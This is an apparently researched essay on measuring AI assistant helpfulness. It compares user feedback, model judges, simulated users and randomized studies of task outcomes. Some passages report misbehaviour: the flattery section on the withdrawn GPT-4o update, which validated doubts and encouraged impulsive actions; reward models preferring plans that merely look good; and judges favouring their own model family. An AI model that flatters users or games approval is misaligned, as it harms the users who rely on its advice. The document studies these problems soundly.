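| Rephrasing a request | 4,773 |
| Replying too soon to have read the response | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the response | 187 |
| Pressing the dislike button | 65 |

Users repeated or rephrased requests more than 230 times for every time they pressed the dislike button, but these repeats are harder to interpret than a dislike. Someone may ask for a poem twice because the first was bad or because they want another. The test for skimming has a similar weakness. It flags users who reply within 30 seconds and take less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response (less than 15 seconds for a 100-character answer), even if they replied quickly because they found what they needed in the first line.

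Users' messages can show more clearly whether a response helped. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined 109 conversations turn by turn and found that, in longer ones, more than half of users' later turns contained feedback on the response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for interpreting programmers' messages to an assistant. "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?" counts as satisfied and "No, that's wrong" as unsatisfied. If a programmer pastes in a new error message without comment, the label is "cannot judge", unless the assistant's last suggestion clearly caused the error.

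In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could detect dissatisfaction that users had reported. Users had labelled 17.8% of the English data as dissatisfied. The researchers scored each model on the share of its warnings that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random warnings would score 17.8%, and the best result was about 33%. Users' words therefore contain evidence of dissatisfaction, but a developer who relied on these models would get many false alarms. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one may help, since a change in how someone writes can be more informative than the words alone.

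Abandoned conversations are ambiguous because people leave both when they have an answer and when they give up. In Chu and colleagues' study, the person playing the system averaged 3.15 turns in satisfying conversations and 2.62 in unsatisfying ones, but one turn may be ideal for a question about a bus time. Leaving is easier to interpret after a complaint. Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately when the assistant handled a complaint badly. They do not give the figure for complaints it handled well, so the bad response may not have been why those users left.

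### Asking about the whole assistant

Surveys can reach users who never press a feedback button, but their questions are usually about an assistant in general. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. They received 388 responses and based their comparisons on the 237 from the second round.

| Assistant | Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Number of ratings |
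|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | 45 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 139 |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 | 40 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | 88 |
| Grok | 3.50 | 26 |
| Mistral | 3.32 | 19 |
| Llama | 2.95 | 21 |

Users of the top three were about equally satisfied, but the assistants may not have been equally helpful. With 45 ratings, Claude's true average among similar users could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. People also tend to stop using an assistant they dislike, so the survey missed many of the least satisfied. Ratings differed more for particular tasks, such as technical work, where Claude averaged 4.00 and Gemini 3.19.

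Users' histories may affect ratings even more than the choice of assistant. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between the highest- and lowest-rated assistants in the table. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants against their first, though those who came to ChatGPT from elsewhere may also have had different needs. Either way, two people can rate the same product very differently, and a developer can't tell from the averages which responses to improve.

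### Predicting likes and dislikes

If models could predict users' reactions, developers would not need to wait for feedback. Researchers often test model judges against onlookers because this is easier than testing them against users. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response. A model's yes/no verdicts matched their most common answer 93% of the time when all five agreed, but 76% of the time when only two did. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two model judges agreed with onlookers in 59% of ratings on average, counting ties, while the onlookers agreed with each other in only 47%. A model can therefore agree with onlookers as often as they agree with each other and still misjudge what the user thought.

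Hong and colleagues took users' own reactions as the standard. Their test contained 1,000 responses that users had liked and 1,000 they had disliked, most from conversations with several turns. Each of 26 models predicted the reaction from the conversation, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Overall | Liked responses recognised | Disliked responses recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
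| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on users' reactions | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models judged responses too favorably, much like the human onlookers in the earlier studies. Offering "neutral" as a third answer made this worse, because models used it for many responses that users had disliked. Asking five models to work out what kind of person the user was before judging the response raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. General instructions to reason step by step did not help consistently.

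The trained judge learned from about 17,000 reactions collected after the test conversations. It was only slightly more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but it missed fewer dislikes. Where dislikes are less common than in the test, it would wrongly flag many liked responses. If users liked 900 responses and disliked 100, the rates in the table imply that the judge would flag 72 of the disliked responses and 161 of the liked ones, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. Real dislikes may also be harder to predict, because the researchers kept only failures that other models had rated as credible and representative, which probably removed some dislikes that had no visible cause.

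The untrained judges GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured responses from their own model families, picking them in 75% to 84% of paired comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underrate responses from its own family. A developer who used one of these models in place of users could end up measuring how closely an assistant resembled the judge.

### Predicting a particular user's choice

The same research group then tested whether judges do better when they know something about the user. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 800 pairs of responses from real use. In some cases, the assistant had shown two answers and the user had chosen one. In others, the user had asked for a new answer, and the researchers assumed that the new one was better. They also made a short profile of each user, covering age group, education, region, life stage, device type, how much they used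 AI and how they usually gave feedback.

| Judge | Matched the user's choice without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, the best untrained model without a profile | 65% | 67% |
| Model trained on requests for a new answer | 77% | 82% |
| Average of ten human onlookers | 83% | Not tested |

Nearly all the benefit of the profile came from 200 pairs where the preferred response suited the user's style better. On these, the profile raised the trained model's accuracy from 62% to 76%. Untrained models without a profile averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, while human onlookers, who also had no profiles, scored 81%. Either the conversations contained clues about style that the models missed, or most people shared the users' taste. Without a profile, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by five points when it reasoned for longer.

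Onlookers did much better here, at 83%, than in Chu and colleagues' study, but the task was easier. Guessing between two responses is right half the time, and people had checked the pairs before the test, which may have removed some puzzling choices. The trained model also had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of evidence that supplied some of the test's answers. Someone who asks for a new answer may only want a second option and still prefer the first.

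A judge's knowledge of the user can also change its verdict on an assistant. Hong and colleagues had assistants write one response with the user's profile and one without. A judge that could not see the profile preferred the response written without it 62.5% of the time. When the judge saw the profile, this fell to 54.8% for the same responses. A judge that doesn't know the user may therefore mark a response down for features meant to suit that user.

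### Simulated users

Some researchers have a model play the user for a whole conversation and report its satisfaction as it goes. Hong and colleagues tested this by having models take over the user's side partway through 150 real conversations and comparing the results with what the users had done.

Of the 12 models simulating users, 11 wrote more realistically when given examples of real users' messages. But of the ten models with complete results on feedback, only three became better at predicting every kind of reaction, such as when a user would press dislike. Realistic language is therefore not enough to show that a simulated user reacts as a real one would.

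The simulated users' satisfaction ratings also sometimes failed to change during a conversation. The researchers asked them to rate four things after each response, including progress towards their goal and how well the response suited them emotionally. With one model, Hunyuan-3, all four ratings stayed the same after the first turn in 82% of conversations. This seemed to happen less when the researchers described each rating in more detail and told the simulated users to find evidence first, but they tested these changes on different models. Ratings that do change may still be wrong, and they can't be checked against the real users, who never gave these four ratings.

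Even perfect predictions of users' reactions would miss the problems that users don't notice. The main *UXBench Pro* test contains 1,000 conversations, all drawn from sessions with negative feedback. Factual errors were the main fault in only 6.8% of them, while excessive length, misunderstood requests and unfinished tasks together made up 63.8%. Factual errors may have been rare, or users may not have noticed them.

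## Whether users know what helped them

Users can't report a factual error they haven't noticed, such as the wrong bus time in Reply D. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to measure usefulness by checking how the user's task turned out, and to replace helpfulness ratings with that measure or at least compare the two.

### How to measure usefulness

The usual experiment gives people a task with a checkable outcome, such as a quiz. Researchers assign each person at random to an assistant or to a group that works without help, then compare the groups' accuracy, time or both:

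measured usefulness = average result with the assistant − average result without it

Here is an invented case with 100 people in each group.

| Group | Correct answers | Helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | None |
| Assistant P | 70% | 3.5 |
| Assistant Q | 55% | 4.2 |

P's measured usefulness is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points, and Q's is 55 − 60 = −5. People did worse with Q than with no help, yet they rated it above P. Without the no-help group, the researchers would know only that people did 15 points better with P than with Q. If people had not been assigned at random, P's result might have been higher because those who already knew the subject chose it.

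Users can sincerely misjudge how much an assistant helped them because they don't know how they would have done without it. A user of Q sees a confident answer and perhaps a final score, but not the score they would have got alone.

Accuracy is not always the obvious measure, and systems can rank differently on different measures. In a study by Lee and colleagues, people writing metaphors with language models made the fewest edits to suggestions from TextDavinci but spent the least time per sentence with the older Davinci.

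### Quiz questions with and without help

Lee and colleagues also ran a quiz with the same four models as in their social dialogue experiment. They recruited 342 crowd workers to answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and US foreign policy, and told them not to use search engines. Each worker had help from one model on half of the questions and no help on the other half. Afterwards, workers rated how helpful the assistant was, compared with not having it.

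| Model | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | Correct answers | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.60 | 69% | 1.36 |
| TextBabbage | 3.84 | 52% | 1.77 |
| Davinci | 3.52 | 48% | 2.09 |
| Jumbo | 3.26 | 54% | 1.67 |

Workers rated Jumbo least helpful, but its users got more questions right than Davinci's and took less time. The accuracy gap is only 6 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 3 on each figure, so chance could explain it. Workers did give the best model the highest helpfulness rating. It also came first on every other measure, and its users outscored people without help in all five subjects. The quiz therefore shows that users can recognise a large difference between models, but not whether they can rank models that perform more similarly.

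Fluency may have influenced the lower helpfulness ratings. Workers gave TextBabbage 3.84 for fluency, Davinci 3.22 and Jumbo 3.17. The models' helpfulness ratings follow the same order, although workers were told in the question to judge helpfulness independently of fluency.

On questions about US foreign policy, TextDavinci scored higher on its own than workers did with its help. Some workers must have asked it the wrong thing or rejected a correct answer, and rating only the responses would not show this.

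### Crosswords

The mismatch was larger when Lee and colleagues gave 350 workers a crossword and a model to chat with for at least half an hour.

| Model | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

Workers found TextDavinci the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it clearly improved accuracy on only one. On another, workers did worse with TextDavinci and TextBabbage than with the other two models. Lee and colleagues suggest that workers mistook these two models' false answers for help because they were confident and fluent. For example, TextBabbage answered "The United States" when asked who won the 2018 World Cup.

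Each combination of model and puzzle had only 17 or 18 workers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit on the other puzzles. Across all five puzzles, TextDavinci's users again got the most letters right. TextBabbage is the more troubling case because it came second for helpfulness but last for accuracy, though only its gap with TextDavinci was statistically significant. The crossword experiment also had no group working without a model, so it can't show whether any of the models helped.

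### Two plans for the same question

A later experiment, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), compared people's preferences directly with their results. It gave 126 people 300 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half trivia that required several facts. Language models had written two plans for each question. Each plan listed steps, such as "find the first tsar", without giving away the answer.

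Users saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one plan at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator or a Wikipedia search, and had three minutes to answer. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. They collected 5,584 choices and 4,388 attempts, with seven to nine attempts per plan.

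Simple averages could be unfair to a plan that happened to go to weaker users. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each item from the same set of answers. Here an item is a question together with one of its plans. In slightly simplified form,

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (skill − difficulty)))

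where γ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. Since both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower difficulty is the more useful.

In this invented example, γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B a difficulty of −0.5.

| | Correct with plan A | Correct with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong user (skill of 1) | 62% | 82% |
| Weak user (skill of −1) | 18% | 38% |

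Suppose plan A goes only to strong users and plan B only to weak ones. The raw results favour A by 62% to 38%, even though either kind of user would do about 20 points better with B. The model can correct this error because it also uses these users' results on other questions. It uses the time spent on correct answers too, assuming that they take longer on harder items. It ignores the time spent on wrong answers, since a slow wrong answer may reflect either a confusing plan or a determined user.

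### What predicted the more useful plan

Balepur and colleagues then checked how often the plan most users preferred was the more useful one. They ran the same check on several stand-ins for users that developers might use, including six reward models and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was tested in two ways, by choosing between the plans and by trying to follow them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

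| Basis for choosing a plan | Matched the more useful plan, mathematics | Matched the more useful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4o's own results with each plan | 57% | 63% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |

Users did little better than chance, and no stand-in exceeded 63%. With 150 questions of each type, neither of the users' figures differs reliably from chance. Over all 300 questions, their true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 60%. Taken alone, the 63% is better than chance, but it is the highest of 18 results, and such a maximum tends to be partly luck.

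The reward models were better at predicting which plan users preferred than which plan was more useful. In trivia, they picked the preferred plan on 60–66% of questions but the more useful plan on only 51–53%. Training an assistant with one of these models could therefore produce plans that look better to users without working better.

These low figures are partly due to noise in the results. If two plans were equally good and each led to the right answer 70% of the time, nine attempts at each would produce an average gap of about 17 percentage points by chance. Some of the plans labelled more useful were therefore probably no better than the plans they were compared with. If the label were correct for 75% of pairs, a judge who picked the better plan 60% of the time would match the label in only (0.60 × 0.75) + (0.40 × 0.25) = 55% of cases, about as often as the users did.

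Another test doesn't depend on these labels. Because the software assigned plans at random, users sometimes got the plan they had chosen and sometimes the other one. If they knew what suited them, they should have done better with the plan they chose, but their accuracy and speed rarely depended on whether they got it. This result also counts against the idea that the majority was wrong only because different people need different plans.

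### Why the better plan can look worse

Users tended to prefer plans with features they could see at a glance, such as fewer steps and, in trivia, words repeated from the question. Five such features accounted for 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but for almost none of the variation in usefulness in mathematics and about 5% in trivia. The preference for shorter plans had some basis in trivia, where shorter plans did tend to be more useful.

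Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less useful plan. Some plans failed in ways nobody could have foreseen from reading them. For a trivia question about where the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from, users preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.

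In other cases, users seem to have stuck with a familiar method. One problem says that a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and asks for her average number of three-point shots. The popular plan worked with totals for all the games and divided at the end. The other worked per game from the start:

345 ÷ 15 = 23 points per game

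23 − 4 − (5 × 2) = 9 points from three-point shots

9 ÷ 3 = 3 shots

Both plans are correct, but only 30% of the people who followed the popular one got the right answer, while everyone who followed the other did.

In 100 failed attempts by people and GPT-4o with the least useful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. For example, one plan told the user to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per bracelet, and the user counted six letters instead of seven. Checking plans for mistakes would not have solved this problem, because a useful plan has to be easy to follow as well as correct.

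The main limitation is that users chose before trying either plan, so the experiment tests whether people can predict what will help them, but not whether they can tell afterwards what did. Developers ask raters for the same kind of prediction when they have them choose between two recipes or two pieces of code without trying them.

### Judging help after using it

People who have finished a task with an assistant have more evidence about whether it helped, but they can still be wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI tools were allowed on each task. The table scales the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

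| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still thought it had saved 20%, when in fact their tasks took 19% longer with it. The measured times came from their own records for each task, so people who logged more hours with AI later remembered saving time. Because no two tasks were alike, the slowdown would have been hard to see without averaging them. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

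The study included only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. It also tested tools from early 2025, and METR (2026), which ran the study, now considers it likely that AI speeds programmers up more than it did then. The slowdown result is therefore out of date, though the finding about human judgement may still hold.

Users now report much larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, while the median estimate of the change in the value of people's work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they had the earlier findings in mind. That could mean they were better informed or just more cautious, and a survey can't establish which.

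People make the same kind of error on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, used 24 small tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a product review. One sample of people predicted how long the tasks would take. People in another sample were randomly assigned to do them with or without GPT-4o.

| | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Seconds saved |
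|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Measured | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People predicted well how long the tasks would take them without AI, but their predictions for working with AI were half the actual time. They seem to have overlooked the time spent writing the prompt, which averaged 49 seconds, and dealing with the response, which averaged another 38. AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easier versions of the tasks. Over all the tasks it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

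Before comparing times, Yu and colleagues removed wrong and poor-quality answers, which made up 4.7% of answers given without AI and 2.3% of those given with it. Someone who cared more about avoiding mistakes than saving time might therefore have been right to ask for help.

Practice with AI made people worse at judging whether it saved time. In a further experiment, one group had to do two tasks with AI and another had to do two without it. Both groups then did two easy tasks with AI optional. The first group used it 44.5% of the time and the second 27.7%. The first group, which had no unaided attempts for comparison, was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it generally was on such easy tasks.

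Help with each step can also fail to improve the final result. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes a problem-solving experiment in which people could pay for AI help. Those with AI made more precise moves than a control group but made about the same progress overall. They formed a good impression of the AI and kept paying for it. They may have judged the individual moves correctly but overlooked the cost of the help.

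Users' actions are not necessarily better evidence of whether a response helped them than their opinions are. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no help, while others worked with one of seven models. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code. These actions correlated with how helpful programmers thought the model was, but not with how well they performed. Models with higher scores on standard coding tests did make programmers faster, though not in proportion to the scores.

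### What people expect of a model

Ratings may also reflect what users heard about a model before they tried it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by misdescribing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of the 162 participants saw a page introducing a model, then worked with one that was as good as described, better or worse. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Participants created an image, wrote a message to an employer and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

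People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. A developer comparing the two groups' ratings could therefore conclude that one group had a better model when both had used the same one.

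Morabito and colleagues also examined why people's impressions changed during the session. The table shows the change in impression, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor.

| Factor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
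| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant, but quality was also the hardest of the three factors to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores. The human raters agreed with each other no better. This noise would hide part of any real link between quality and impressions. The other two factors were more likely to show a link, because the same person reported both the factor and the impression.

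Expecting AI to help doesn't always change how people rate a task afterward. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a placebo experiment in which people did a simple pointing task while believing that AI was supporting them. They expected to do better, and most later said they had noticed the support, but their ratings of workload and usability after the task did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary condition. One possible reason is that people can feel whether they are hitting a target, while the quality of a joke is more open to opinion.

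Hiding the models' names removes much of the problem. In TuringAdvice, for instance, raters did not know which advice came from a machine. Blind comparison is harder in ordinary use, where people know which assistant they have opened. Users may also recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden.

People can also be wrong about why they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they required, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no overall relation to their choices. Effort had the strongest relation, with a correlation of 0.60.

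Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with two formulas. The one that weighted the factors by what people said predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, and the one that took its weights from their behaviour predicted 61.3%, a difference of 27 out of 750 choices. People also ranked effort close behind urgency (2.18 on average, compared with 2.06), so they were less mistaken than the reversed order suggests. The study is about when people want help, and nobody received any, but its results are a reason for developers to be cautious about designing an assistant from a questionnaire.

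### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A system that learns from users' approval can learn to please them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

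Part of the training had rewarded responses according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It describes this as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. It had given the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

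This episode is evidence that users can approve of responses that developers and experts consider bad for them. It is weaker evidence about measured usefulness, because OpenAI did not report whether anyone's decisions or relationships turned out worse. The researcher Myra Cheng worries that flattering advice will leave people less able to handle uncomfortable situations, because it makes friction with others so easy to avoid (Stanford University, 2026). That harm would take time to appear, and users would struggle to trace it to a conversation. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its output with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, but users may not rate the more critical response higher.

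### When there is no answer to check

Defenders of ratings can reply that quizzes and coding tasks are convenient to test but don't represent everything people want from an assistant. There is no answer key for questions such as how to tell a friend bad news or whether to change career. If evaluators relied only on measured usefulness, they might optimise assistants for the tasks that are easiest to mark.

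Researchers can sometimes measure what happens to people later instead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems.

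The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. Well-being was temporarily lower after the advice, perhaps because discussing a problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby. If people follow advice because they expect it to help, these results suggest that many expected too much. But well-being is a broad measure, and advice could improve someone's job application without making them happier within three weeks. The trial also had no group with no conversation, so both kinds of chat might have helped, or neither.

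The trial still found differences between versions of the assistant. People whose assistant had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and later reported higher well-being than people whose assistant did not. A developer could use this result to choose between two designs, even though there was no right answer to judge each response against.

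### The cost of measuring results

Measuring results takes far more work than asking for a preference. Balepur and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their user study, which used only short questions with known answers. Becker and colleagues paid programmers $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 for 246 tasks of two hours each. By the time such a study ends, the models it tested may be out of date.

It is also becoming harder to recruit people for a comparison group that works without help. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. Many others declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay probably discouraged some too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

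The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. In its raw estimates, AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger but says the data can't reliably establish their size. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

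Balepur and colleagues suggest collecting results only for selected cases, asking experts such as teachers to judge the rest, and training users to look past superficial features. These are reasonable ways to reduce measurement, but each would need checking against results.

### Whose goal counts

Ignoring what users want in favour of what is good for them would also be paternalistic. Balepur and colleagues raise this objection themselves, comparing an assistant that pursued only usefulness to someone who makes you eat your vegetables. They respond by looking for responses that help users and that users also like.

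The objection is strongest when the researcher has picked a goal the user doesn't share. Lee and colleagues scored their crosswords by correct letters, but people also do crosswords for fun. One worker remarked that the puzzle might be less fun if the AI supplied every answer. For that person, a model that left more squares empty could have been better, even though it would have scored lower on accuracy.

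This argument is weaker against the plan study and the programming trial, because both asked about matters of fact. Balepur and colleagues asked users which plan would help them answer accurately and quickly, and Becker and colleagues asked programmers how AI had changed their working time. Respecting people's right to choose their own goals doesn't require believing their estimates. Programmers who know that AI slows them down may still prefer to use it because the work is more pleasant, but those who wrongly think it saves time are basing that choice on false information.
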